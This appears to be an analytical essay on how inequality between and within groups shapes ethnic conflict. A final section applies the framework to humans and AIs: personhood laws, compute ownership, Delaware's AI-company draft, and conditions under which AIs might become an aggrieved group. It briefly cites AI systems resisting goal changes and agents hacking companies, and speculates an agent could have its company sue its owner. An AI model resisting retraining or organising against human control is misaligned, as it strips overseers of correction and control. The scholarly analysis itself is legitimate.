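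The estimate is so extreme partly because the violence was so concentrated. More than half of the districts had no recorded deaths, and one district had 1,992 of the roughly 6,300 in the data. The wealth index was also available for only 175 of the 246 cases. When the researchers split the period in two, the effect was strong from 1997 to 2003 but not statistically significant from 2004 to 2014. The study therefore mostly explains why a few places were so violent during one national crisis.

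### The threat felt by dominant groups

As an explanation, Gubler and his co-authors argue that Indonesia's Muslim majority is prosperous in many places, so where Christians have a similar spread of wealth, they are prosperous too. Members of the majority may then see the minority's success as a threat to their own standing and way of life. Gubler and his co-authors call this symbolic threat, to distinguish it from competition over particular jobs. Competition also spreads, because a minority with its own teachers, traders and officials competes with the majority's middle class as well as its poor.

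The argument then depends on the relative size of the groups. In a society with a 90 per cent majority and a 10 per cent minority, economic similarity could give almost the whole majority a motive for violence. If the minority were poor, its members might be angry, but they would be few and would expect to lose a street fight. The only members of the majority with a strong economic motive would be those competing with the minority for badly paid work. According to this argument, a poor minority with a grievance is more likely to turn to separatism, because rioting would gain it very little.

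One of their historical examples is the destruction of Greenwood, a wealthy Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, in 1921. White attackers of all classes took part, and members of the elite helped supply weapons. The case shows that visible success can provoke an attack, but it is much weaker evidence that equality can, since most Black Americans at the time were far poorer than white Americans and had fewer rights in practice. The attackers may have resented Greenwood as an exception to a hierarchy that was still firmly in place.

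The town of Poso, in Central Sulawesi, fits the theory more closely. Dutch colonial rulers had favoured its Christians, who still held most government jobs in the 1970s. Muslims then moved in from other islands, became the majority, and gained many civil service posts. Muslim migrants also planted cocoa, which became more profitable, while local Christians kept to their traditional crops. By the late 1990s the two communities were fairly evenly matched. The Asian financial crisis then pushed unemployment to as much as 50 per cent, and rivalry over the post of district head, who controlled contracts and jobs, helped set off years of rioting from 1998. Events in Ambon, in the province of Maluku, followed much the same course.

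But in both places the economic positions of the two groups had recently changed. Christians had lost a privileged position and Muslims had gained one, so the violence could have come from the change rather than the resulting equality. Stewart's argument that privileged groups fight when they fear losing their position would explain Poso just as well, except that the group with most to lose was the Christian minority, not the majority. Gubler and his co-authors accept that their data cover only one point in time and cannot separate the two explanations. They do not know whether Muslims and Christians who had lived side by side as economic equals for a century would riot in the same way.

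Another problem is that the study found no effect of economic similarity on provocations. If similarity makes a majority feel threatened, it should lead to more provocations as well as more deaths. The results better fit a narrower claim, that similarity affects how many people join in once violence has begun. The researchers had no data on what rioters felt or feared, so they could not test whether a sense of threat was the mechanism.

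Selway's review describes some support from elsewhere. In an unpublished conference paper, he and Gubler compared riots across countries and found that inequality between ethnic groups was associated with more riots in very diverse countries but fewer in countries with a dominant majority. Fjelde and Østby's African study linked group inequality to more communal violence, most strongly in regions where the largest group was severely disadvantaged. Gubler and his co-authors expect this pattern, because a poor majority has both a grievance and the numbers to act on it. Riots may therefore depend on whether the larger group has a reason to fight, rather than on how unequal the groups are.

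Other research on Indonesia is mixed. Selway counts eight studies of the severity of communal violence there. Three found that group inequality increased it, two found that inequality reduced it, and three found no significant effect or mixed effects. The most useful study for explaining the disagreement is by Deters and Nimeh, who tested many kinds of inequality in the same districts. Unequal access to water was associated with more deadly violence, while inequality in malnutrition and in the quality of people's floors was associated with less. They suggest that a water supply is a public sign of whom the government or community favours, whereas floors and food depend mostly on a family's own income. This fits the survey evidence that unfair treatment predicts support for violence better than poverty does. But testing many indicators will produce some contrasting results by chance.

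### Mixed villages and mixed cities

Gubler and his co-authors expected mixed neighbourhoods to make violence less likely in the countryside and more likely in towns. In a village where Muslims and Christians live together, people know one another and often depend on one another, so it is hard to recruit one group to attack the other. City neighbours may share a staircase for years but have no workplace, place of worship or friends in common. A neighbour's wedding procession or cooking smells can then seem like a provocation, and nobody is in a position to stop a rumour. Once fighting starts, churches and mosques that draw people from many districts can bring in supporters who have never met the people they attack.

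The data fit the urban half of this prediction well. In urban districts, a rise of 0.3 in residential mixing was associated with 1.8 times as many sparks and 2.5 times as many deaths. The data fit the rural half less well over the whole period, but from 1997 to 2003 mixed rural districts had fewer sparks and far fewer deaths than segregated ones.

One of the worst episodes took place in Malifut, in North Maluku, where the government had settled Muslim migrants from the island of Makian in 16 villages, next to 11 villages reserved for the mainly Christian Kao and Jailolo peoples. In October 1999 the Kao and Jailolo destroyed all 16 Makianese villages and drove out some 16,000 people. Almost 2,000 people died in the cycle of revenge that followed. This rural violence between segregated communities was much closer to what the theory of reinforcing cleavages would predict than the riots in Poso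 and Ambon were.

Varshney's earlier research on India found that the mixed cities that avoided riots between Hindus and Muslims were those with strong ties between the two communities. Living side by side seems to be dangerous mainly where the communities lack such ties, and an index based on addresses does not measure them.

### One overlap among several

The evidence on civil war best fits the view that inequality is one of several dangerous overlaps between social divisions, and that it is more dangerous when the others are present. Inequality gives a group a motive to fight, while a separate territory, language or religion helps it organise. This would explain why Cederman and colleagues found an effect of economic inequality only in wars over territory, although their method also makes that result more likely.

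Latin America is a useful test because ethnicity there overlaps with income but much less with religion. Its indigenous and Black populations are much poorer than its white ones, but most people of every ethnic group are Catholic. Mainly for that reason, ethnicity and religion score 0.90 on average on Selway's index, the highest of any region, compared with 0.61 in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet bloc. If inequality alone made groups rebel, Latin America should have had many ethnic civil wars, but Vogt found that ethnic rebellion was rare in the former settler states, which include most of the region. Inequality without the other overlaps seems to produce protest and left-wing insurgency more often than ethnic war. However, this is only one part of the world, and the other explanations for Vogt's result apply here too.

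It is harder to say whether the other overlaps are dangerous without inequality. Selway's result for religion suggests that they are, but it could reflect differences in wealth or power that he did not measure. There is also some evidence that inequality is dangerous without any other overlap, since poverty and political exclusion each raised the odds of war separately. But nearly all the groups in that study already had their own language or religion, which is largely what made them ethnic groups. Researchers who study ethnic war therefore cannot easily observe inequality between groups that differ in nothing else.

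Better data would only partly solve the problem, because there have been too few civil wars. Class, region and religion can each reinforce or cut across ethnicity, which gives eight possible combinations. Selway's dataset covers 70 outbreaks of civil war, an average of fewer than nine per combination, and they are probably spread very unevenly. With so few cases, estimates of the separate effect of each overlap, and of each pair of overlaps, would be very uncertain.

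The claim that inequality becomes more dangerous as divisions overlap has much weaker support for riots. The Indonesian study suggests that the opposite may be true where a prosperous majority lives alongside a minority, at least during a crisis. A government that narrowed the gap between two such groups might therefore reduce the risk of a separatist war and, for a time, increase the risk of riots.

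## Inequality within groups and the choice between group and class conflict

In Brill, 45 Hill people earn 10 a year and 5 earn 30. Those five could pay for a rebellion, but they might feel closer to their comfortable River neighbours than to poor Hill farmers. Their presence could therefore make the Hill people either more or less likely to fight.

*Unequal We Fight* (Kuhn and Weidmann, 2015) describes two opposing views on whether inequality within a group makes it more likely to rebel. On one view, a group needs a common identity to act together, and large gaps between its members weaken that identity. Stewart argued in 2000 that poor members may resent rich ones and identify with poor people in other groups. On the other view, rebellion needs both money and people willing to fight, and a group with rich and poor members has more of both.

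### Groups whose members are equally poor

Everyone belongs to both an ethnic group and a class, and Siroky and Hechter ask which of the two people will organise around. Their answer depends on inequality between groups and inequality within them:

| | Low inequality within groups | High inequality within groups |
|---|---|---|
| High inequality between groups | Ethnic conflict | Ethnic and class loyalties compete |
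| Low inequality between groups | Little economic basis for either | Class conflict |

Brill belongs in the top left cell. Arden, where each group is half rich and half poor, belongs in the bottom right. The two countries have the same overall inequality, but the Gini coefficient among the Hill people is 0.25 in Arden and 0.15 in Brill. An organiser in Brill who calls on Hill people to rise up is also calling on nine-tenths of the country's poor. In Arden the same call would leave out half the poor and include half the rich, so a class movement would make more sense.

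Siroky and Hechter tested the theory in more than 100 countries, using data on cross-cutting cleavages, ethnic wars and class conflicts, and found support for it. Their results also fit the finding by Buhaug and colleagues that high inequality between individuals made non-ethnic civil wars more likely but not civil wars as a whole. Still, the evidence is thin. Selway reviewed 51 studies in 2017 and counted only one on whether a conflict was ethnic or class-based.

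Guatemala is a difficult case for the theory. Indigenous people there were much poorer than other Guatemalans, yet the rebels fought in the name of class. This could fit the theory if inequality within the groups was also high, which would put Guatemala in the top right cell. But the theory is less useful in that cell, because it does not predict whether loyalty to group or to class will be stronger.

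Coups offer a more direct test of whether equality within a group makes it more ready to act. In *Ethnic inequality and coups in sub-Saharan Africa*, Houle and Bodea (2017) used household surveys to estimate inequality between and within 141 ethnic groups in 32 countries from 1960 to 2005. Inequality between a group and others made the group more likely to stage a coup only when inequality within it was low. Houle and Bodea argue that members with similar incomes want similar things from the government, and that inequality with other groups makes them think of themselves in ethnic terms.

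The surveys began long after 1960, so for the earlier coups the researchers had to use inequality data from decades later. A successful coup may itself change who is rich by giving the plotters' group better jobs and more public money.

The result may not apply to civil wars either, because a coup needs far fewer people than a civil war does. The plotters are usually soldiers whom the state already pays and arms, so they can do without rich backers. But they need to be confident that other soldiers from their group will join them or at least stay in barracks.

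Class inequality may affect coups and civil wars differently. Houle (2016), in *Why class inequality breeds coups but not civil wars*, argues that it increases conflict over who gets what, but also makes rulers do less "coup-proofing", meaning measures that protect them from their own army, often by dividing or weakening it. Without these measures, an army is better able to seize power but also better at defeating rebels, so class inequality could make civil war either more or less likely overall.

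### Money from the rich and fighters from the poor

The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray developed the best-known argument that internal inequality makes a group more dangerous. In *A Model of Ethnic Conflict* (Esteban and Ray, 2011), two groups compete over a policy, such as whether to demolish a mosque and build a temple in its place. A group is more likely to get its way the more activism it engages in relative to its opponent, where activism includes anything from demonstrations to murder.

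Each person decides how much time and money to give. For a member of the group that wants the change, the payoff is

px + u(w(1 − s) + cs − r)

where p is the chance that the group succeeds and x is how much the person cares about success, which Esteban and Ray call radicalism. The rest of the formula covers the person's own finances. Someone who could earn w by working full time spends a share s of their time on activism, for which the organisation pays at the rate c, and donates r. The function u gives the value to them of the money they have left.

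People who could earn less than c, the rate paid to activists, do better as activists, while those who could earn more stay at work and may donate money instead. The rate adjusts until donations are just enough to pay everyone who chooses activism. Payment can take forms other than cash, such as free meals or the promise of a job.

Suppose Hill people donate half of whatever they earn above 12. In Brill, the five who earn 30 would give 9 each, or 45 in total. That would be enough to pay four poor Hill people to fight, at slightly more than the 10 each could earn by working. If all 50 Hill people earned 12 instead, the group would have the same total income, but nobody would donate anything and each fighter would cost more than 12.

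Esteban and Ray prove a general version of this. If some people who earn less than the activists' rate become poorer, and only people who earn more than it become richer, the group's activism cannot fall, and it must rise if any of the group's donors are affected. This is because more people are willing to fight for that rate, and the people who gain money are those most likely to donate.

In the model, the effect of inequality between groups is less clear. When a whole group becomes richer, it can afford to donate more to the conflict, but its members also give up higher wages if they fight. Closing the gap between a poor group and a rich one could therefore increase or reduce conflict.

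Paying fighters also helps with the free-rider problem, although it partly moves the problem to donors, since a rich man could still leave the funding to others. But his donation might pay for dozens of fighters, so he has more reason than a single recruit to think his contribution matters.

When their article appeared, Esteban and Ray knew of no systematic study of whether inequality within a group increased its violence against other groups, so they relied on cases, including the 2002 anti-Muslim violence in the Indian state of Gujarat and Sri Lanka's civil war. For Gujarat, they cite reports that migrants in Britain and the United States, many of them from upper castes, funded a Hindu nationalist organisation, while poor members of low castes and tribal peoples did much of the killing. The attackers used voter lists and sales-tax records to find Muslims' homes and businesses. In Sri Lanka,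 both sides drew most of their soldiers from poor, low-caste rural families.

These cases make the division of labour plausible. But they all come from places where violence occurred, and the poor probably do most of the fighting in every kind of war. The cases therefore cannot show that violent groups are more unequal than peaceful ones.

### Measuring inequality within groups from space

Kuhn and Weidmann made that comparison. They expected a group to rebel when inequality between groups gave it a motive and inequality within the group gave it the means to recruit. In their account, poor people are cheaper to hire and easier to coerce or indoctrinate.

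They cite evidence from Burundi that poverty helps recruitment. In a small survey of former fighters from the civil war there, three-quarters had joined freely, and most of these had expected payment in cash or goods. Another study found more recruitment in villages where the rains had failed. This evidence supports the argument about poor recruits, but does not show that rich members of the same group paid them.

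Kuhn and Weidmann measured inequality within groups worldwide using satellite images of night lights from 1992. They split each group's homeland into cells about 10 kilometres across, divided each cell's light by its population, and calculated a Gini coefficient from the results. They left out cities, where people of different incomes and ethnic groups live too close together for the method to separate them. They compared groups that did not dominate their country's government, in 7,279 group-years from 1993 to 2010.

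Groups with more internal inequality were more likely to enter a conflict with the state. According to Kuhn and Weidmann, a group's yearly risk rose about eightfold, from 0.18 per cent at the low end of the scale (a Gini coefficient of 0.32) to 1.5 per cent at the high end (0.98). The coefficient in their main model, 2.08, implies a smaller but still large increase, about fourfold. They found a similar pattern when they compared only groups in the same country.

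They also tested whether internal inequality mattered more for groups that were excluded from power. The coefficients imply these odds of a new conflict, relative to those of a group with low internal inequality and a share of power:

| | Low internal inequality | High internal inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Shares power | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Excluded from power | 1.8 | 8.2 |

These figures match the theory well, but they are imprecise. In simulations based on the model, internal inequality had a clear effect among excluded groups but no clear effect among included ones. This does not prove that the effects differ, and the coefficient for the difference between them was not statistically significant.

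The evidence that economic gaps between groups strengthen the effect of inequality within them is even weaker. The coefficient for the interaction between the two was also not significant, and it was negative, so internal inequality multiplied the odds of conflict by slightly less in groups that were much richer or poorer than average. In percentage points, its effect rose slightly in those groups, from about 2 to 2.5, but only because they had a higher risk of conflict to begin with.

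The biggest doubt is whether the lights measure inequality in wealth. The method compares places, so it would miss the difference between a landlord and a labourer in the same village. A score of 0.98 means nearly all the light per person comes from a few cells and the rest of the homeland is almost dark. That describes many remote regions with few power lines, whether or not anybody there is rich. The researchers did not control for terrain or distance from the capital, so remoteness could explain part of the result, as it could for the earlier findings on poor groups.

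They compared their scores with household surveys for 251 African groups and found a correlation of 0.46 after leaving out the most urban cells. So the lights reflect inequality between people to some extent, but much of the variation in the scores must come from something else.

Surveys avoid some of these problems. *Regional Inequalities and Civil Conflict in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Østby, Nordås and Rød, 2009) used them to compare regions of 22 countries and found that conflict was more likely to break out both in deprived regions and in regions with large internal inequalities. Kuhn and Weidmann object that a region is a poor substitute for an ethnic group. The objection is fair, since a region can be unequal because a rich group and a poor one both live there.

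Huber and Mayoral concluded that inequality within groups drives conflict. They used more than 200 surveys from 89 countries to split each country's inequality into inequality between groups and inequality within them. Kuhn and Weidmann report that, in a 2012 version of this research, the link between civil war and inequality between groups was positive but rarely significant. The inequality measures were national averages, so they could not show whether the most unequal groups were the ones that fought.

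Huber and Mayoral (2019) later used new survey-based estimates of inequality within ethnic groups to study how violent civil conflicts become. They found strong evidence that conflicts were more violent where this inequality was high. This is the closest test of Esteban and Ray's theory, because Esteban and Ray assume that the groups are already in conflict and explain only how much effort they put into it. Kuhn and Weidmann extend the theory to when conflicts start, which it was not designed to explain.

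None of these studies rules out that something else makes groups both unequal and violent. Jung (2019), in *The Motivating and Mobilizing Effect of Inequality on Civil Conflict*, tried to isolate the effect of inequality by using differences in tariffs and in how much land countries have, which in standard trade theory affect how income is distributed when a country trades. Jung found that a 5 per cent increase in inequality between individuals raised the probability of conflict by 3.9 percentage points. This is better evidence of cause and effect, although tariffs also change prices and government revenue, which could cause conflict in other ways. The estimate also does not separate inequality within groups from inequality between them.

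### Choosing a side and paying for the fight

The two views could be compatible, because Siroky and Hechter try to explain which division people fight along, while Esteban and Ray try to explain how much fighting a group can sustain once people have taken sides. In their 2011 article, Esteban and Ray take the ethnic division as given and accept that class conflict may dominate where economic inequality is severe enough. Equality within a group could therefore make ethnic conflict more likely, though inequality within the group could make that conflict deadlier.

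This works only up to a point. Esteban and Ray also modelled the choice between class and ethnic conflict in 2008, for a country like Arden where both ethnic groups have the same mix of rich and poor. The poor have a reason to start a class conflict but little money for it, and the rich usually have no reason to start one. An ethnic group, however, includes both rich people who can fund a conflict and poor people who can fight in it. The rich may fund an ethnic conflict to prevent a class conflict, even if they would prefer peace. The model therefore predicts that any conflict in Arden is likely to be ethnic, whereas Siroky and Hechter would expect it to be about class.

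That prediction depends on the relative value of the ethnic and class prizes. Esteban and Ray first assumed that the two were equally valuable. The preference for ethnic conflict held when they made the ethnic prize somewhat smaller, but a poor majority that stood to gain enough from redistribution could still choose class conflict.

Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2011), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*, add two reasons why class revolt is difficult. The poor lack the means to win, and workers cannot easily take over the work of owners and managers. People from different ethnic groups, by contrast, often compete for the same jobs, so the winners can benefit immediately by driving the losers out.

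Nepal's civil war suggests that a movement of the poor can do without rich backers. Before the fighting, Maoist organisers spent up to a year visiting villages to explain their aims and persuade people that force was necessary. Later in the war they also abducted recruits, apparently concentrating on districts where inequality had grown fastest. Caste and ethnicity mattered as well as class, but the rebels relied heavily on persuasion and coercion, which the model leaves out.

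The other evidence on countries like Arden is mixed. Siroky and Hechter's test supports the prediction of class conflict. But the Indonesian riots were deadlier where Muslims and Christians were more alike in wealth, which is evidence against it. Esteban and Ray's theory could explain this if both communities had rich members to pay for the violence and poor ones to carry it out, but Gubler and his co-authors did not test that.

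The two sides also make different assumptions about the rich members of a group. Esteban and Ray get their clear result by changing people's incomes while keeping their commitment to the cause the same. Houle and Bodea think income affects what people want. If so, the five richest Hill people might see no reason to fund a rebellion, and their wealth would not help it.

In Esteban and Ray's model, a group's activism also depends on how commitment is distributed among its members. When commitment becomes more uneven among the group's donors, activism falls, because the most committed donors raise their contributions by less than the others cut theirs. Activism rises when the richer members are also the more committed. So a group is most dangerous in the model when its members have unequal incomes but are all strongly committed to the cause, and the rich are the most committed.

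Political exclusion could produce that combination, because it gives rich members a grievance of their own. A wealthy Hill merchant who can never hold office has a reason to fund the rebellion that poor Hill farmers would fight in. This would explain why internal inequality seemed to matter more among excluded groups in Kuhn and Weidmann's data.

In their example of Côte d'Ivoire, Kuhn and Weidmann ask why northerners rebelled in 2002 but the Baoulé, who had also lost influence under Gbagbo, did not. They argue that northerners rebelled because they were more unequal among themselves and included many herders and seasonal labourers, whereas most Baoulé farmed their own cocoa land. They treat the two groups as equally wealthy on average, which is doubtful given how poor Langer found the north to be. Northern leaders also had a stronger motive to rebel after the ban on Ouattara and the purge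 of northern officers. The case fits the theory because the northerners had both poor recruits and leaders with a reason to fight, but it cannot show that they would have stayed at peace if they had been more equal.

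## How rights, compute and control are divided between humans and AIs

Studies of human groups measure who holds income, land, public office and respect. The closest equivalents for humans and AIs are legal rights, compute, control over decisions and credit for work. In late 2026, humans have legal rights and AIs do not, but most humans have neither compute nor final control over decisions. The human/AI line is therefore not a case of perfectly reinforcing cleavages, in which humans would have all four and AIs none.

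### Legal rights

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains that today's AI systems are legally the property of the companies that create them, and that those companies' leaders decide what happens to the systems. An AI has no private-law rights, so it cannot own anything or make a contract in its own name. It also cannot sue for harm, although the company that owns it can sue if, for example, a hacker destroys it.

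Companies have these rights too, so a legislature could extend them to AIs without deciding whether AIs resemble people. Four US states have passed laws to prevent this.

Idaho was the first US state to bar legal personhood for AI, in 2022. Liebman recounts in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) that the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law prohibits government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, according to AGORA's summary, *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024). Tennessee's law, which dates from 28 April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the state code's definition of "person", according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *HB 849*.

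Other states may follow. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Democratic legislator in Kentucky proposed another in September. Not all of these bills are mainly about AI. The sponsor of Washington state's bill was reacting to a local vote that gave a river legal rights, and the bill also denies legal status to the weather and astronomical objects.

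The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* covers only AI and goes much further. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors or managers. Anything an AI system produced or managed would belong to the person responsible for the system. Owners would have to keep proper control of any system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety.

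The bill has been in a House committee since September 2025, according to LegiList's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that the legislature was unlikely to pass any AI regulation before its December deadline. If the bill doesn't pass by then, it will lapse and its sponsor will have to reintroduce it next year.

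These laws stop courts and officials from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. They took no rights away from AIs, which had none. The Regulatory Review overstates their effect when it objects that they close the question permanently because none has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. A legislature can repeal them like any other ordinary law. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers.

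### Delegated and final control

The main move in the other direction comes from Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the 500 largest US companies are registered. A draft bill, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new kind of business, the artificial intelligence company, managed by an AI agent. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) explain in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that such a company could sue, be sued, and hold property at its agent's direction. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs a company leading work on the scheme. They want agents' dealings to be traceable and injured parties to have somebody to sue, aims that have little to do with the interests of AIs.

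The state would test the idea for 30 months under official supervision. Quinn (2026) reported on 19 November, in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, that nobody had yet introduced the bill in the legislature. The plan also has opponents in Washington, where the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked the governor in October for documents about it and warned that his investigation could lead to federal restrictions, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

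Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, a paper opposing AI personhood, argue that the scheme would in practice give the agent the rights of a corporation. The draft only partly bears this out. The rights belong to the company, which must have exactly one owner, either a human or an ordinary Delaware business. The agent and the owner would divide decisions as follows:

| Decision | Who makes it |
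|---|---|
| Running the business day to day | The AI agent |
| Paying out profits to the owner | The agent or the owner |
| Changing the company's stated purpose | The owner |
| Choosing the agent | The owner |
| Changing the agent's abilities or training | The owner |
| Closing the company | The owner, a court or the state |

The agent would thus have delegated control, meaning it could make decisions for as long as someone else allowed it to, while the owner would keep final control. The draft does give the agent one possible way to resist. The owner owes the company duties of loyalty and care, and the agent directs the company's lawsuits, so the agent could perhaps have the company sue the owner. But the owner could then retrain the agent, or close the company and keep whatever remained after its debts were paid.

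Delegation on this scale does not need a new law. Quinn describes an experimental shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires the human staff. Luna manages people but has no legal claim to the shop or to its own job.

Humans have secure legal authority to stop an agent, but their ability to do so in practice is less certain. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which AI systems resisted attempts to change their goals, and TechSpot mentions recent incidents in which agents hacked other companies. The Delaware draft requires applicants to swear that they have the technical means to terminate their agent, which would be unnecessary if owners could always do so.

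Very few humans have final control over a leading AI model. A customer can cancel an agent's task or close an account, but only the developer can retrain or withdraw the model. But if the developer releases a model for anyone to download, anyone with enough compute can retrain a copy, and nobody can delete every copy.

### Credit for work

AIs have no obvious equivalent of cultural status, the fourth dimension in Stewart's account. The closest is recognition for their work, such as being named as an author. Many academic journals do not accept AI systems as authors because they require an author to be able to take responsibility for a paper. Under this rule, a mathematician can acknowledge that an AI system found the key step of a proof, but cannot list the system as a co-author.

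The Ohio bill rests on a similar idea, since it would treat AI systems as incapable of bearing liability and attribute whatever they produce to the person responsible for them. Even so, credit is less firmly divided than legal rights, because a journal can change its authorship rules without a change in the law. But an AI accepted as an author would gain no rights from it and could not object if someone removed its name. Any argument over these rules is also between groups of humans, so it would be weak evidence of a status conflict between humans and AIs.

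### Owning compute and using it

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google held the most, which Epoch AI attributes to Google's use of chips it designs itself. The estimates miss some owners.

The companies that own AI compute are not always the ones that use it. Epoch AI notes that Google divides its compute between its AI laboratory, its other products and outside customers who rent it. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented theirs, though both have shown interest in buying their own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training models and running them. These developers use a growing share of AI compute,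 but according to Epoch AI, most of it probably still goes to others.

AIs physically use nearly all of this compute, because its purpose is to train and run them, but no AI owns or rents any of it. The owner or tenant decides which model runs, for how long and on what task. A plantation labourer does not hold the land he works, and an AI has even less say over the chips it runs on. Ownership and tenancy are therefore better measures of who has compute than use is. Measuring by use would make AIs the rich group and humans the poor one.

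### Applying the cross-cuttingness index

Selway's index shows how differently rights and compute relate to the human/AI line. It is 0 when two divisions coincide completely and 1 when they are independent. Imagine a population of 1,000 humans and 1,000 AIs in which all the humans have legal rights and ten of them own a significant amount of compute:

| | Have legal rights | Have no rights | Own significant compute | Own none |
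|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 990 |
| AIs | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

For rights, half of the population has them. If rights had nothing to do with being human, 500 humans and 500 AIs would have rights, and 500 of each would not. All four actual counts differ from the expected 500 by 500, so each adds 500²/500, or 500, to χ². The total is 2,000. There are 2,000 individuals (n) and two groups on each division, which makes m equal to 1, so the index is

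1 − √(2,000/2,000) = 0

For compute, there are 10 owners and 1,990 non-owners. If ownership had nothing to do with being human, each group would have 5 owners and 995 non-owners, so all four counts are off by 5. The two counts of owners each add 5²/5, or 5, to χ². The two counts of non-owners each add 5²/995, or about 0.025. The total is about 10.05, and the index is

1 − √(10.05/2,000) ≈ 0.93

In this population, every human has legal rights, but knowing that someone is human barely helps you predict whether they own compute. Rights separate humans from AIs, while compute mainly separates ten humans from the AIs and the other 990 humans. Final control over leading models seems to be divided more like compute than like rights. If only one of the 1,000 humans had it, the index would be about 0.98.

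The figure of ten owners is invented, and the result depends on who counts as an owner. Millions of people hold shares in Google or Microsoft, often through a pension fund. If half of the humans counted as owners through such shares, the index for compute would fall to about 0.42. Counting only a few humans seems more realistic, because a small shareholder has no real say in how the chips are used. But this approach defines ownership as control, while a study of income would need to account for dividends.

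### Where the measures fail

The index is as high as 0.93 only because almost nobody owns compute. A value this high would normally suggest that both groups include owners and non-owners in similar proportions, but every owner is human, so knowing that an individual owns compute is enough to tell that it is human. The invented country of Doune had a similar pattern, with five very rich River people and everyone else equally poor. The index reflects the fact that most humans have no compute, but is little affected by the fact that no AI has any.

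The formula that Cederman and colleagues used for the gap between groups, [ln(g/G)]², has the opposite problem because it can't give the AIs a score. It compares a group's average, g, with the average for everyone, G, and the AIs' average is zero, which has no logarithm.

Replacing the zero with a small number does not help, because the result would depend almost entirely on which number the researcher picked. If AIs had 1 per cent of the average, they would score about 21. With the coefficient of 1.73 from the 2011 study, their odds of entering a conflict would be more than eight quadrillion times those of a group at the average. At 0.1 per cent, the score would more than double. Cederman and colleagues fitted their model to ethnic groups that all produced something, so it cannot sensibly be applied to a group that owns nothing.

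It is also unclear how to count AIs. A model is a large file of numbers produced by training. A company can store copies of it on many machines, and each copy can serve many users at once. Each separate run, such as one conversation or task, is an instance. An agent that starts ten helpers to search ten databases could count as one AI or as eleven, and all of them may stop running within a minute. Hoel and Aguirre describe the leading systems as "swarm-like" and think this makes them even less suitable for personhood.

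The choice matters much more for some measures than for others. The next table keeps the same 1,000 humans, ten of whom own all the compute, and changes only the number of AIs:

| AIs counted | Index for rights | Index for compute | Humans' score on the gap formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, as if counting models | 0 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1,000,000, as if counting instances | 0 | 0.90 | 48 |

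Both indices barely change when AIs are counted differently, so the contrast between rights and compute does not depend on the count. The gap formula is useless here, because changing the count moves humans from almost exactly average to far richer than average, although nobody has gained or lost anything. The count also determines whether AIs are a tiny minority or a vast majority, and Stewart expects small and large deprived groups to behave differently.

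Retraining makes AIs even harder to count. Under the Delaware draft, an owner could change an agent's abilities and training while it remained the company's manager. It would legally be the same manager, even if its skills and aims had changed. A census taker would have to decide whether this was one AI that had changed or two AIs, one of which no longer existed.

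## Whether AIs would become an aggrieved group

AIs have no legal rights and own no compute, but a gap alone does not start a rebellion. For inequality to turn AIs against humans in the way that it turns some ethnic groups against their governments, five things would have to be true:

1. AIs treat other AIs as their own group.
2. They compare their share with that of humans and object to the difference.
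3. They blame humans in general for it.
4. They have no stronger loyalty that cuts across the human/AI line.
5. They can organise, and they expect to gain from doing so.

Ethnic groups pass on much of this through upbringing. Hill children in Brill, for example, learn from their families who their people are, what counts as fair and whom to blame when something isn't. An AI would have to learn all of that in training or from what it reads while working. For both AIs and humans, ties to the other group and the ability to organise depend mostly on circumstances.

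Training does give language models some ingroup bias. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 language models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which had only learned to predict text, favoured the ingroup and disparaged the outgroup, as did some of the models that developers had trained further. The models presumably learned this bias from people's writing, where "we" nearly always refers to humans, so the result does not show that they think of AIs as "we".

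### A taste for AI-written text

The claim that AIs favour AIs usually starts from an experiment that Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) report in *AI–AI bias*. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write a competing description of each. The same five models then chose which of the two to recommend. Each pair appeared in both orders, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. Research assistants also chose between the two versions, without knowing who had written them.

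The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the AI-written version, for texts by two OpenAI models:

| | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36 | 89 | 29 | 66 |
| Papers | 61 | 78 | 49 | 60 |
| Films | 58 | 70 | 57 | 56 |

The comparison with people matters because AI-written text might be better, in which case people would choose it too. For products, people clearly did not prefer it. But the human figures are rough because they come from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item. Laurito and his co-authors see the difference as a possible form of implicit discrimination against humans.

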